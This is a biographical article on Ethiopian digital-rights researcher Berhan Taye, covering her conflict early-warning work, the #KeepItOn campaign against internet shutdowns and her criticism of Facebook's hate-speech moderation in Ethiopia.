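# Berhan Taye: digital rights researcher and campaigner against internet shutdowns

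## Education, conflict work and first technology research, up to 2017

Berhan Taye, who also publishes as Berhan Taye Gemeda, is an Ethiopian researcher on technology and social justice. She led #KeepItOn, the global campaign against internet shutdowns, at the digital rights organisation Access Now, and later ran a project on the harms of AI in African countries. She came to the field from peace studies and conflict prevention, with no training in computing. Before she criticised the technology that outsiders bring to African countries, she worked for an intergovernmental body that used software to predict violence, and came away doubting how much it changed.

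Digital rights are human rights, such as free expression and privacy, applied to the use of digital technology. An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet or mobile service that keeps people in a place from communicating. It may affect all service, only mobile data or only certain platforms. Content moderation is how a platform decides, through people or software, which posts stay up, come down or reach fewer readers.

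### Conflict early warning at CEWARN

Taye grew up in Addis Ababa. At sixteen she volunteered at a local women's affairs office, taking notes while survivors of partner abuse gave testimony. She then earned a BA in International Relations at Malmö University in Sweden, according to *Berhan Taye*, a profile by her employer, Access Now. Most of the public detail on her early career comes from *What are the technologies that intervene in war?*, a 2017 profile by a research project she worked on, the Tech for Social Justice Project. That profile is sympathetic to her, and most of the judgements in it are her own.

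In 2012 she became a communications assistant at CEWARN, the Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanism. CEWARN belongs to the Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), though the profile mistakenly calls CEWARN a nonprofit. IGAD is a bloc of East African states that first worked together on drought and took on peace and security in the 1990s. According to IGAD, CEWARN dates from 2002 and first dealt with conflicts among pastoralists, the herding communities along the region's borders. Hailu (2012), in *Anticipate and prevent violent conflicts*, explained that CEWARN chose these conflicts because cheap assault rifles had made cattle raids much deadlier and because herders constantly crossed borders, so a raid could turn into a quarrel between governments.

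CEWARN's warnings began with field monitors who lived in the communities they watched. They recorded violent incidents and the conditions around them, including the weather, livestock raids, deaths and the movements of security forces. ReliefWeb's *Conflict Early Warning in the Horn*, CEWARN's own account of its first phase, puts the number of variables at 47, while Farah gives 52. Analysts at a research institute in each country checked the reports. A custom-made program, the CEWARN Reporter, stored and sorted the data and ran a first analysis.

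Taye recalled that the tool worked like a traffic light, marking an area as a red or yellow zone according to what had happened there over the previous four weeks, and that it flagged places where conflict was about to break out. The program chose the colour by weighing several dozen indicators against one another, a step her description leaves out. The tool also listed possible responses. In a 2011 alert, CEWARN noted that local peace committees had caught the raiders and recovered the animals in most cases, then recommended talks among the groups before the rainy season, when it expected the violence to escalate.

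A national unit in each member state and the local peace committees then had to act on the warning. The 2017 profile describes the committees as made up of "elder women and youth" and presents them as CEWARN's alternative to sending soldiers. But according to CEWARN, the committees also had members from the provincial administration and the government's security forces, as well as religious and traditional leaders and civil society groups.

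Hailu, who was CEWARN's communications officer when Taye arrived, described one response, based on a real case. On a Sunday evening the director received a text message saying that attackers, apparently from Ethiopia, had killed 22 Kenyan herders and driven off their cattle. Within two hours senior officials in both capitals knew of it. Texts, calls and emails went back and forth for four days, until the authorities had arrested the attackers, seized their weapons and recovered the animals. The system's fast communication kept the raid from setting off others, though it had not forecast the raid itself.

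Taye spent two years meeting people from every side of the region's conflicts while the killings continued. "They talked about their gains, interests, and who has more control, territory, weapons," she recalled. She felt she was losing herself, saw little change, and went back to university.

An independent evaluation gives a more favourable view of CEWARN's record, at least for the years before she left. The US Agency for International Development, one of CEWARN's funders, commissioned it. Reynolds and Wepundi (2016), in *A Performance Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Sustainability*, drew on 106 people who worked with IGAD and its agencies. They found "strong success" against cross-border pastoralist conflict, though more in some countries than in others, but also that the warning system had largely stopped working after mid-2014. Money was short, and CEWARN's secretariat had abruptly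 changed how it gathered data. The field monitors' contracts ended and data collection stopped for nearly a year in Kenya, Uganda and South Sudan, and for four or five months in Ethiopia.

These findings do not really contradict Taye. The evaluators praised work on raids between herding communities, while she complained that warnings could not change the motives of the people fighting. Hailu, who wrote in favour of CEWARN, similarly conceded that its long-term effect would depend less on local interventions than on governments changing policy and dealing with the causes of conflict.

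### Women's mobile data in Kenya

Taye earned an MA in Peace Studies and Public Policy at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, where she researched criminal violence and transitional justice, the ways societies deal with past mass abuses. She also worked on land rights legislation in Cape Town. She researched the gap between women's and men's internet access in Kenya for the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that works to make broadband cheaper.

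In *Mobile Data Plans in Kenya*, Gemeda and Thakur (2017) used a 2016 phone survey of 500 women and 500 men who had mobile internet. They sorted the data bundles of Kenya's three largest operators into three types. A full-cost bundle gives access to the whole internet until the data run out or expire. A service-specific bundle is cheaper but mainly covers certain apps, such as WhatsApp or Facebook. A zero-rated service is free but covers only the sites the operator has chosen.

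Since Kenyan women earn less than men on average, one might expect them to favour the cheap, restricted plans. The survey found the reverse. Some 74% of women relied mainly on full-cost bundles, against 67% of men, while 15% of men and only 4.4% of women relied mainly on service-specific ones. The difference held after controls for education, age, employment and weekly spending on data. Lower income seemed to show up in the size of the bundle instead. About 35% of women bought the smallest, 150 megabytes, against 25% of men, and no woman in the survey bought the largest. (The sizes are estimates, which Gemeda and Thakur worked out from what people said they spent each week.)

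It is less clear why women passed over the cheaper plans. Gemeda and Thakur suggested that operators aimed the plans at men, citing a discounted television service with many sports channels, but they also thought women might not know about the plans. They wanted Kenya's regulator to require operators to report their users by sex, and proposed using public funds for internet access to lower costs for women. The survey covered only people already online, so it could not measure the larger gap between men and women in internet use. They cited earlier research on that gap from poor areas of Nairobi, where 57% of men and only 20% of women used the internet.

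### The Open Web Fellowship and #MoreThanCode

In August 2016, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, announced Taye as one of eight Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows (Mozilla, 2016). The other seven were developers, security specialists and data scientists. The programme placed each fellow with a civil society organisation for ten months. The Ford Foundation, which co-funded it, described the aim as training "public interest technologists", people who make a career of using technical expertise for the public good (*Announcing the 2016 Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows*, 2016). Taye worked with Research Action Design, which does community-led research, and with the Open Technology Institute, which works on technology policy at the think tank New America.

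The fellowship paid for part of her work on the Technology for Social Justice Field Scan, a study of people who use technology for social ends, mostly in the United States. Its report, *#MoreThanCode* (Costanza-Chock, Wagoner and colleagues, 2018), appeared in August 2018. It lists Taye third of six named authors, with Sasha Costanza-Chock, Maya Wagoner (also an Open Web Fellow), Caroline Rivas, Chris Schweidler and Georgia Bullen. Her two host organisations led the project, and eight partners, among them Upturn, Coworker.org and The Engine Room, helped to design the study and interpret the results, an approach known as participatory action research. The findings therefore belong to a large group and not to Taye alone.

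The team interviewed 109 people and held 11 focus groups with 79 more. It also compiled a database of 732 organisations and projects, and examined tax filings from over 40,000 nonprofits, as well as more than 14,500 job advertisements. The partners nominated the first interviewees, who then suggested others, and the team kept adjusting its invitations to reach a wider mix of people. An appendix, the Tech for Social Justice Project's *A. Methodology*, warns against treating the results as representative of anyone beyond the participants. The team could not draw a random sample because there is no agreed list of who belongs to this field, and it had deliberately sought out women, people of colour and others whom the technology sector tends to leave out.

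Participants used 252 different terms for their work. Of the 96 who filled in a worksheet on terms, only 18 identified with "public interest technology", the label that the Ford Foundation, one of the study's funders, was promoting. Some said they felt pressure to describe their work in funders' language to get money. About half, including a few software developers, did not call themselves technologists.

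The findings on what works are closer to Taye's own concerns. According to the Tech for Social Justice Project's *Executive Summary*, participants from every sector named community-led design as the most successful model, in which the people a tool is for take part in every stage of making it. They said that "parachuting" technologists into a community rarely works, although it is often well funded. Half described barriers such as racism and sexism, each mentioned by a third of participants. The report recommended binding accountability to communities, publishing diversity figures, giving more recognition to workers other than programmers, and supporting technology cooperatives. It also called for more resources to maintain and improve proven tools, not only to pilot new ones.

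### Imported technology and Ethiopia's state-run internet

By the time of the 2017 profile, Taye was living in Addis Ababa again. The government ran the only internet provider. According to the profile, under three percent of Ethiopians were online, the government had cut access several times in the past year during protests, and encryption tools such as the messaging app Signal were illegal.

Technical measurements from the period support the general picture of state control. Between June and October 2016, Amnesty International and the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a project that collects network tests from volunteers, examined the state provider's network. Amnesty International's *Ethiopia* reports that they found WhatsApp and at least 16 news outlets blocked. OONI's *Ethiopia* includes deep packet inspection among the methods, in which network equipment looks inside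 traffic to decide what to let through.

In a Ford Foundation video from her fellowship, Taye said that with Twitter and Facebook blocked during a mass protest, people could not check how many had died or been arrested, or find a friend who had stopped answering. She called access to the internet a right and said the public should govern it as a utility.

She was much less enthusiastic about technology in general. In the 2017 profile she objected to the assumption that the word means computers. She counted vaccinations and herbal medicines as technology, and said that in her parents' villages it might be water coming out of a pipe. Before proposing a tool, she would ask people what technology meant where they lived. She added that sometimes the problem "is not about technology".

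Her main example was a digital security workshop that foreign activists had held for Ethiopian bloggers. The authorities later arrested the bloggers on charges that included using an encryption tool the trainers had suggested. She did not name the bloggers in the profile, but the story closely resembles the case of Zone 9, a blogging collective. Ethiopian authorities arrested six of its members and three journalists on 25 and 26 April 2014 and held them for 11 weeks before charging them under an anti-terrorism law, as The World's *Ethiopia's Zone9 Bloggers Acquitted of Terror Charges* (2015) recounts. Prosecutors charged a seventh blogger, Soliana Shimeles, in her absence. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ethiopia* (2014), she was accused of coordinating training with Security in-a-box, a free online guide to protecting against surveillance. The guide's makers, Front Line Defenders and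 the Tactical Technology Collective, said the authorities had presented the use of its tools and tactics as evidence.

Taye's account emphasises the foreign trainers more than the charges did, since prosecutors accused one of the bloggers herself of organising the training. The record supports her main point that learning to protect oneself online became part of a terrorism case. PEN America's *In Ethiopia, Protecting Yourself Online is a Crime* reported that this especially alarmed rights activists, including PEN, because they often promote such training to bloggers in repressive countries. The court threw out the terrorism charges in October 2015, but the case was not over when Taye spoke. In April 2017, Civicus Monitor's *Ethiopian court lays fresh criminal charges against two Zone 9 bloggers* reported that two of the acquitted men would face new charges related to inciting violence.

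She concluded from this that encryption offers limited protection. She might be able to encrypt her email, she said, but a person under torture will quickly hand over the passphrase. Encryption protects messages in transit and on a locked device, but the police can get around it by arresting whoever holds the key. She said trainers, who were "mostly white men", overlooked this because they did not understand the dangers their students faced. Her argument is sound for people the state has already singled out, but weaker for everyone else, because Human Rights Watch had documented government monitoring of email and telephone calls, which encryption makes harder. Taye also said the government had "every back door that they want", but offered no evidence.

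She said foreign funders made a similar mistake. They overlooked the structures a community already had, chose a leader themselves and promised to solve the problem within three years. Then they wore people out collecting their stories and moved on. She also thought Africa's own technology hubs, about 300 by the profile's count, were looking for the next Uber when they could have been working on social problems. Even the civic-minded hubs copied Code for America, a US nonprofit that improves government services, and she found it "very neutral in this time of injustice". Code for America helped fund the project that published the remark.

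She said that giving computers to schoolchildren is good, but that if the children have no electricity to charge them, "you haven't done much."

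## The campaign against internet shutdowns at Access Now, 2018 to 2021

Taye had spoken about government internet blackouts as a fellow, and in her next job she campaigned against them. By September 2018 she was leading #KeepItOn at Access Now, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' statement *In Ethiopia, mobile internet cut in the capital amid clashes and protests* (2018). By the end of June 2020 she was Senior Policy Analyst and Global Internet Shutdowns Lead, and by late September she had become Africa Policy Manager while keeping the shutdowns role. By then Felicia Anthonio had taken over as campaign lead, and Taye advised the coalition on policy and advocacy. According to her Access Now profile, Taye also held a visiting research post in Nairobi, at Strathmore University's centre for intellectual property and information technology law, known as CIPIT.

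She left Access Now between late November 2020, when she was still writing for its website, and 3 March 2021, when its press release *#KeepItOn report* (2021) gave her title as "former Africa Policy Manager".

### Confirming a shutdown

About 70 organisations launched #KeepItOn in 2016 (Rosson and Anthonio, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, 2026). By early 2020 the campaign had 210 members in 75 countries, including advocacy groups, research centres, news organisations and groups that measure network traffic. Reports of shutdowns come from members, through an email list, and from the press, telecom companies and Access Now's digital security helpline. Staff compare these reports with public measurements, such as Google's figures for traffic to its services and OONI's volunteer-run tests.

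The measurements cannot always confirm a shutdown. According to Access Now's *Shutdown Tracker Optimization Project (STOP)* (2023), a guide to the method written after Taye had left, staff sometimes have only news reports or personal accounts to go on, and they leave cases they cannot verify out of the count. Taye took much the same approach in her report on 2019, *Targeted, Cut Off, and Left in the Dark*. She listed 11 shutdowns in Yemen and noted that several sources had claimed far more, which she and her colleagues could not confirm.

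On 17 September 2018, people in Addis Ababa protested over clashes on the city's outskirts in which attackers had targeted ethnic minorities. Media reports put the death toll at at least 23, and Amnesty International put it at at least 58, including five people shot as police dispersed protesters. Mobile internet went down on the day of the protests. The next day, Taye told CPJ that she had confirmed the shutdown by analysing traffic data and speaking to about 20 people across the city.

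Taye needed both traffic data and accounts from people in the city. A drop in traffic shows that many devices have gone offline, but a damaged cable can also cause one. People in the city could say who had lost service. Taye reported that fixed lines still worked, so the cut affected only mobile users, though many Ethiopians had no other way to get online. She said the cut made it harder for journalists to check what was happening and for residents to find out where it was safe.

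Her evidence could not show who had ordered the cut, so CPJ, a member of the coalition, asked the authorities. The prime minister's chief of staff said on 19 September that mobile data was back, but referred questions about the cause to Ethio Telecom, the state-owned operator. Someone who answered the phone there said there had been a "problem" with the internet. CPJ published its account two days later and urged the government to keep the internet on during unrest. Freedom House, a US organisation that rates internet freedom by country, later cited CPJ in listing the case as a three-day shutdown, so the public record relies partly on Taye's check.

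Besides publicising shutdowns, the coalition tried to prevent them. Before elections it wrote open letters to governments, and it gave people tools for getting round blocks. Some groups went to court. In June 2020 Taye's Access Now posts covered two rulings against governments. The court of the West African bloc ECOWAS found that Togo had acted illegally by cutting the internet during protests in 2017, and civil society groups in Indonesia won a case over shutdowns in Papua and West Papua.

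### Ethiopia's 23-day shutdown

Abiy Ahmed became Ethiopia's prime minister in April 2018 and promised to respect free expression, but the shutdowns continued. In June 2019 his government cut the internet nationwide for at least ten days after assassins killed the president of the Amhara region and other officials. From January to early April 2020 it cut phone and internet services in parts of the Oromia region, where troops were reportedly fighting a rebel faction. These services were still cut off when COVID-19 reached the country.

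On 29 June 2020 unknown attackers in Addis Ababa shot and killed Haacaaluu Hundeessaa, a popular musician who had campaigned for political representation for his ethnic group, the Oromo. Protesters in the capital and across Oromia demanded justice. At about nine the next morning the government shut down the internet across the whole country, according to Access Now's *Back in the dark* (2020).

NetBlocks, a network monitoring group, put connectivity in the first hours at 1% to 2% of its usual level in *Internet cut in Ethiopia amid unrest following killing of singer* (2020). Connectivity rose to 11% over the first week, though ordinary users were still offline. According to the Internet Society, a nonprofit that keeps its own record of shutdowns, those who stayed connected in Addis Ababa included the African Union, United Nations agencies, international hotels, big businesses and government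 offices. Ride-hailing companies said the shutdown badly restricted their work. The shutdown also made it harder for the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, which has its headquarters in the city, to spread information about COVID-19.

The government restored fixed-line broadband and Wi-Fi in mid-July but left mobile data off. On 21 July Clément Nyaletsossi Voule, a UN expert on the right to peaceful assembly, asked it to restore mobile service too (UN, 2020). Full access returned on 23 July.

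Access Now later estimated that the blackout had affected more than 100 million people, nearly the whole population. Far fewer must have lost internet access. Freedom House cites an estimate that 21.1 million Ethiopians, or 18.5% of the population, used the internet in January 2020. Others may still have noticed the cut, since NetBlocks' users also reported trouble getting phone calls through.

The government said it was trying to prevent speech that could further inflame ethnic tensions, and it had reason to worry. Over 200 people died in the protests and violence after the murder, according to Freedom House, and Oromo attackers reportedly targeted people of other ethnic groups and non-Muslims in Oromia.

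Taye first responded on the day of the cut, saying that people need credible information in a crisis. She said the shutdown was causing "further confusion, powerlessness, and anxiety" among Ethiopians at home and abroad. In mid-July she added that the government should deal with what kept causing the violence, and that a shutdown was not "a constructive or suitable approach". In a joint statement, Access Now's #KeepItOn coalition went further, arguing that shutdowns "only escalate crises" and help authorities hide atrocities, but it offered no evidence of escalation.

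These points do not fully answer the government's argument, because a shutdown could stop a call to attack the neighbours from spreading that night even if it left the causes of violence untouched. The timing is a bigger problem for the government's argument. Freedom House reported that much of the violence came before the shutdown, which therefore could not have prevented it, though more people might have died afterwards if the internet had stayed on. The campaigners accepted that online posts could incite violence, and on 27 July Access Now published an open letter asking Facebook to stop people using its services to do so in Ethiopia.

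Research on India gives some reason to doubt that governments use shutdowns mainly to keep the public safe. *Strategic disruptions* (Miner, 2025) found that shutdowns there were concentrated in areas with less support for the ruling party. They tended to follow violence by the opposition and come before an escalation in military violence. Concern for public safety could explain why shutdowns followed violence, but it does not explain why they were concentrated in those areas. The order of events cannot prove that shutdowns cause military violence, because officials may cut the internet when they already plan to use force.

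Good Authority's *In dozens of countries, governments rely on internet shutdowns to hide repression* also links shutdowns to state violence, with Syria as its main case. These studies are better evidence about repression by governments than about violence between communities, which was the Ethiopian government's stated concern and on which neither side had much evidence.

### Tanzania's 2020 election

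Ahead of Tanzania's presidential election on 28 October 2020, the authorities restricted text messages first. The telecom regulator ordered operators to suspend bulk SMS and bulk voice services, which send one message to many phones at once, from 24 October to 11 November. According to Global Voices' *Internet throttling, SMS blocking in days leading up to election in Tanzania* (2020), the regulator's director-general wrote that keeping these services running was likely to "jeopardize the security and safety of the country". Ordinary texts also reportedly failed to arrive if they contained election-related words or the names of opposition leaders.

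Access Now and 28 other groups wrote to President John Magufuli and the regulator, asking them to keep all channels open. Taye called on the regulator to withdraw its order. "Censorship and free and fair elections do not go together," she said. On 27 October, the eve of the vote, people in Tanzania began to report that they could not reach social media. In *As Tanzania votes, government forces telecom companies to escalate censorship* (2020), Access Now also urged the operators to resist the government's demands.

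Technical tests support the reports about social media. OONI's *Tanzania blocks social media (and Tor?) on election day* (2020) compared new test results from volunteers' phones and computers with results from earlier months. WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Telegram had worked before but now failed on several networks, in the same way each time on a given network. Twitter also failed. OONI was less sure about Instagram and YouTube, because it had few tests of them, and about Tor, a tool for getting around censorship, because congestion could have caused the failures. OONI's software does not test text messages, so there was no comparable evidence for the claim that operators filtered them by keyword.

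The tests also showed that networks blocked Messenger differently. On one, the system that turns a site's name into a numerical address returned the wrong address for Facebook. On others, the address was right but some connections failed. Each operator probably carried out the order in its own way.

### MTN and its first transparency report

The largest operator Taye challenged was MTN, a South African company with customers across Africa and the Middle East. Her opinion piece *MTN’s opaque policies and role in internet shutdowns trigger alarm bells* appeared in BusinessLive on 29 September 2020, after MTN had appointed a new chief executive, Ralph Mupita. The same day, a group of civil society organisations published an open letter inviting him to talk.

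Taye wrote that MTN's subsidiaries had been involved in at least eight shutdowns in 2019, by the coalition's count, and that the company had not properly explained how it handled shutdown orders. It had publicly endorsed the right to communicate freely, but often did not answer letters from civil society groups. She also argued that disclosure would serve MTN's commercial interests, since investors rely on it to judge risk and customers want to know their rights are safe. She noted that MTN ranked eighth of 12 telecom companies in the 2019 index by Ranking Digital Rights, which scores companies on their published policies, and conceded that it was "not the worst".

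MTN did not answer the specific allegations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MTN did not respond to allegations that it has facilitated human rights*. It described its human rights policy and staff training in general terms and promised a transparency report, a public account of the demands it gets from governments. The report came out in the second week of November. In Access Now's *MTN transparency could shed new light on digital blackouts in Africa*, Taye called it "a timely first step for a company with an opaque history". She was one of many people pressing the company, and Access Now named nine other groups, including ARTICLE 19 and Paradigm Initiative. MTN had already promised Ranking Digital Rights that it would improve.

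Two weeks later, she and a colleague, Bridget Andere, reviewed the report in *MTN’s first transparency report marks a milestone, but raises questions*. They praised MTN for listing government requests for 2019 by country and naming the laws and authorities behind them. But for each country, MTN had combined shutdown orders with other kinds of request, such as those about SIM cards, and published a single number, so readers could not tell how often a government had ordered it to cut the internet.

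Taye and Andere also found serious mistakes in the legal sections. For Nigeria, where MTN had received more than 4,500 requests, the company cited three bills that were not yet law. For Ghana, it cited an article of the constitution about property rights and a "Law for Intervention of Communication of 2010" of which they could find no public record. It also said every statutory body in Ghana could make requests, though some had no mandate to do so. They argued that if MTN had used these texts to decide which requests to accept, it had failed to protect its customers. They asked it to publish shutdown orders separately and to explain what it did to resist improper ones.

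In its 2020 index, Ranking Digital Rights found that MTN had improved more than any other company. The transparency report came out too late to count toward that finding. Ranking Digital Rights also noted that MTN had complied with numerous shutdown orders between 2019 and 2020, including in Benin, Guinea and Sudan.

Publishing more did not lead MTN to refuse more government orders. Its *Transparency Report* commits the company to human rights "while remaining compliant" with its legal obligations and licence conditions. MTN told Business Report (2025) that it had complied with government directives as the law required, while arguing for policies that would minimise disruption. Zhang and Wessenauer (2026), who assessed MTN for a later edition of the index, noted that the company warned in its latest transparency report that it might block social media under lawful orders. An operator that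 defies a government risks its licence, so disclosure was probably the more realistic demand.

### The yearly count

Access Now published its report on shutdowns in 2020, *Shattered Dreams and Lost Opportunities* (2021), in March 2021, after Taye had left. The report names her as its only writer, "in collaboration with the Access Now team". The coalition had documented at least 155 shutdowns in 29 countries, including 109 in India, six in Yemen and four in Ethiopia. In 28 cases, the authorities cut both broadband and mobile service. *Left in the dark* (Bacchi, 2021) reported that cuts to mobile internet made up 73% of the total.

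The total was about a quarter lower than the 213 shutdowns Taye had reported for 2019. Taye (2021) cautioned that this did not mean shutdowns had done less harm or that digital rights had improved. "Everyday existence didn't move online last year, it came to a standstill," she said of the people affected. Bangladesh restricted the internet in Rohingya refugee camps for 355 days, and Belarus disrupted it for 121.

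Her caution was sensible, because the count gives every shutdown the same weight. Ethiopia's 23-day national blackout added one to the total, as could a two-hour cut in a single Indian town. Under Access Now's guide, when an Indian authority cuts service for a few hours on several days, each cut may count separately, because each may have its own government order. But a series of cuts during school exams in Iraq or Syria counts once. India's large share therefore partly reflects the coalition's counting rules.

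The newest figures are much higher. Rosson and Anthonio recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most so far. The coalition first announced 296 shutdowns in 54 countries for 2024, as reported in TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* (2025), but has since raised the count to 304 in 55 countries, as reported in Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026).

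| Year | Shutdowns | Countries | Coalition members when the count came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 213 | 33 | 210 |
| 2020 | 155 | 29 | 243 |
| 2024 | 296, later 304 | 54, later 55 | 345 |
| 2025 | 313 | 52 | 366 |

More members can find more shutdowns, especially short or local ones that once went unnoticed. New technology also adds cases. The 2025 total includes 14 cuts to satellite internet, up from four in 2024, and few people had such connections in 2020. But better monitoring is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Outside India, the total rose from 46 in 2020 to 248 in 2025, and 95 of the 2025 shutdowns were in Myanmar, where a military coup in February 2021 led to civil war. Conflict was the most common trigger worldwide in 2025, with 125 shutdowns.

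Taye's report on 2019 listed 25 shutdowns in 14 African countries, up from 17 in 10 countries the year before. The coalition initially counted 21 shutdowns in 15 African countries for 2024. For 2025 it counted 30, again in 15 countries, according to Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026), including eight in Tanzania, which had another election that year.

Other trackers get different totals because they define a shutdown differently. The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* counts a blocked service only if the block is national, while #KeepItOn also includes local blocks and deliberate slowdowns. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), an audit of the organization's records, found that it was getting harder to tell deliberate cuts from accidental infrastructure failures.

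## Hate speech and automated moderation on Facebook in Ethiopia, 2020 to 2022

On 27 July 2020, four days after the national shutdown ended, Access Now published an open letter to Facebook about incitement in Ethiopia, co-signed by 35 other organisations. Taye was one of the signatories' contacts with Facebook, which addressed its reply to "Berhan and Peter". The Africa Freedom of Expression Exchange's list of signatories included the Ethiopian Human Rights Defenders Coalition, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and two groups from Myanmar, where UN investigators had found that people used Facebook to turn the public against the Rohingya minority.

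Access Now's *Open letter to Facebook on violence-inciting speech* (2020) first called for steps Facebook could take immediately. Ethiopians could already report posts in Amharic and English, and the signatories asked Facebook to add Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya. They also asked it to keep its recommendation software and advertising from spreading incitement, consider temporary limits on mass sharing, and preserve the posts it removed as evidence for victims and courts. They wanted an early warning system built with local groups as well.

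Their long-term demands were more expensive. They wanted enough reviewers for every language spoken in Ethiopia, all familiar with the country's politics and history. They asked for regular figures on complaints, response times and removals. They also wanted Facebook to assess the human rights risks before entering any new market and to publish the results.

After weeks of condemning the government for cutting people off, Taye now wanted Facebook to take speech down. The signatories argued that international law on free expression does not protect incitement to violence, hostility or discrimination. Removing a post is also a narrower measure than a shutdown, which silences everyone. The same letter criticised the shutdown, adding that Ethiopians abroad could keep posting incitement while the local groups that might report it were offline.

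The two positions are consistent, but the second depends on Facebook distinguishing incitement from speech that is only angry or offensive. If it does this badly, it will also delete legitimate posts, including reports about the violence. Skilled reviewers and published figures would reduce that risk but not remove it.

Facebook took eleven weeks to answer. Its human rights director, Miranda Sissons, offered a meeting and wrote that Ethiopia had been in the company's highest priority tier for almost a year. Sissons (2020) promised to remove content that broke the rules "when it is reported to us". She did not say how many reviewers there were or answer the demands one by one. The next month, war broke out between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that had dominated Ethiopian politics before Abiy.

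### Volunteers' reports to Facebook

By autumn 2021 Taye was an independent researcher. She and other volunteers listed hateful posts in spreadsheets and sent them to Facebook, whose staff often asked them to explain why a post was dangerous. "They completely lack context," she said in VICE's *How Facebook Is Stoking a Civil War in Ethiopia*. When the volunteers used Facebook's ordinary reporting tool, the company often replied that plainly hateful posts did not break its rules. Facebook removed some posts only after the volunteers sent them directly to its human rights staff.

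Staff needed help with some of the vocabulary. Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International, wrote in *2nd Petitioner’s Supporting Affidavit to the Petition* (Tekle, 2022) that Facebook users called him a "junta" and a "woyane" to mark him as Tigrayan or a member of the TPLF. He also quoted a post from an account with over 86,000 followers urging people to "cleanse" Amhara territory of the "junta lineage". A reviewer who knew only the dictionary meaning of "junta" might read the post as a complaint about army officers.

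Other people who reported posts had similar trouble. Facebook ran a "trusted partner" programme for local organisations. Gathimba (2026) reports in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that one Ethiopian partner recalled staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". Facebook sometimes acted, but slowly. VICE described an Amharic post of 30 October 2021 that appeared to call for genocide and stayed up for about 24 hours, long enough for several accounts to repost it.

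Taye resented doing this work. She said the volunteers carried on only because nobody else would get the posts removed, and that Facebook should do it, since the company was "making billions off this content globally".

### The posts about Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. On 9 October 2021 a Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with 50,000 followers, posted his picture. According to *Petition* (Meareg and Tekle, 2022), the caption gave his name and ethnicity and accused him of having "carried out abuses" while hiding at the university. One commenter asked why nobody had "sucked his blood". On 3 November a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

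Taye said that she and many others had reported a post with the professor's picture, and that Facebook had replied with an automatic message saying the post did not break its rules. The professor's son, Abrham Meareg, also reported posts. Facebook removed one after the murder, but another was still up in December 2022, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta sued for £2bn over Ethiopia hate speech revealed by Bureau* (2022).

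She remembered the post as a call for his death. The caption of 9 October does not openly call for that, at least in the petitioners' translation, though some of the comments come close. She may have meant a different post. If she meant this one, it supports her complaint about context, because readers could recognize the threat only if they knew how dangerous it was in Bahir Dar that autumn to be named as a Tigrayan and accused of secret wrongdoing.

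### Whether the software could recognise hate speech

After Abrham Meareg and Tekle sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, Taye explained on American public radio, in WNYC Studios' *Is Facebook Responsible in Ethiopia?*, why she thought the company kept failing. She said first that where Facebook lacked people who knew a language, naming Amharic, Tigrinya and Swahili, an automated system that did not understand it decided which posts stayed up.

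The evidence for 2020 supports her. VICE reported that an internal audit that year found no automated detection of hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's two largest languages. By late 2021 the company had built some. Two of its managers, Ndegwa and Smith, wrote in *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* that it could now review content in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya, and that its software could find hate speech in Amharic and Oromo before anyone reported it. They did not say the software could do this in Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, where the war began.

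Ndegwa and Smith also reported that between May and October 2021 the company acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia on Facebook and Instagram, and detected about 98% of them before users reported them. These figures make it hard to accept Taye's flat statement to VICE that the AI "doesn't work".

But the 98% is a share of the posts Facebook acted on and does not measure how many it missed. Facebook would have acted on most hateful posts if there were 100,000 in those months, but on fewer than one in twenty if there were two million. It did not publish an estimate of the total. An internal report from 2021, which VICE quoted, put the share of hate speech that Facebook acted on at "as little as 3-5 percent", though that was not a figure for Ethiopia.

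For *‘Now is the time to kill’*, the campaign group Global Witness worked with the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen and the legal nonprofit Foxglove to test Facebook's Amharic checks. They chose 12 of the worst Amharic posts that people had already reported to Facebook, with equal numbers aimed at Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people. Some called directly for killing or starving a group. The team submitted each text as an advertisement with a future publication date and deleted it once Facebook had made its decision, so that nobody would see it.

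Facebook approved all 12. When Global Witness told the company, a spokesperson agreed that it should have rejected them. A week later the team submitted two more examples, and Facebook approved both within hours.

Twelve hand-picked texts cannot give an error rate for Facebook as a whole. The team submitted them as pictures of text, which may have made them harder for software to detect. Meta objected that it can review advertisements again after they go live, a stage this test never reached. Facebook had also removed seven of the 12 original posts. Still, these were blatant examples in Ethiopia's main language, and Global Witness pointed out that Facebook says it holds advertisements to a stricter standard than ordinary posts. It is hard to see how a working Amharic system could have approved all 14.

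The test does not show whether a person or software rejected Taye's own reports. She inferred that it was software because the message was automatic and, she reasoned, no sane person would have approved such a post. But a company can also send a standard message after a human decision. Meareg and Tekle, who were suing Meta, wrote that posts that users report go into a queue for human moderators. If so, the person who saw her report may have been too rushed to judge it properly, or unable to read it.

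### How many moderators there were

Media Matters noted that Taye had been asking Facebook for more moderators who understood Ethiopia since her time at Access Now. In the radio interview, she first said that no people were moderating posts like those about the professor, then that Facebook had fewer than ten moderators for over 10 million Ethiopian users. She gave no source for that number, and it conflicts with the one in the lawsuit she was discussing. Tekle put the number of moderators at 25, covering three of Ethiopia's roughly 80 languages. Facebook declined to give VICE a number.

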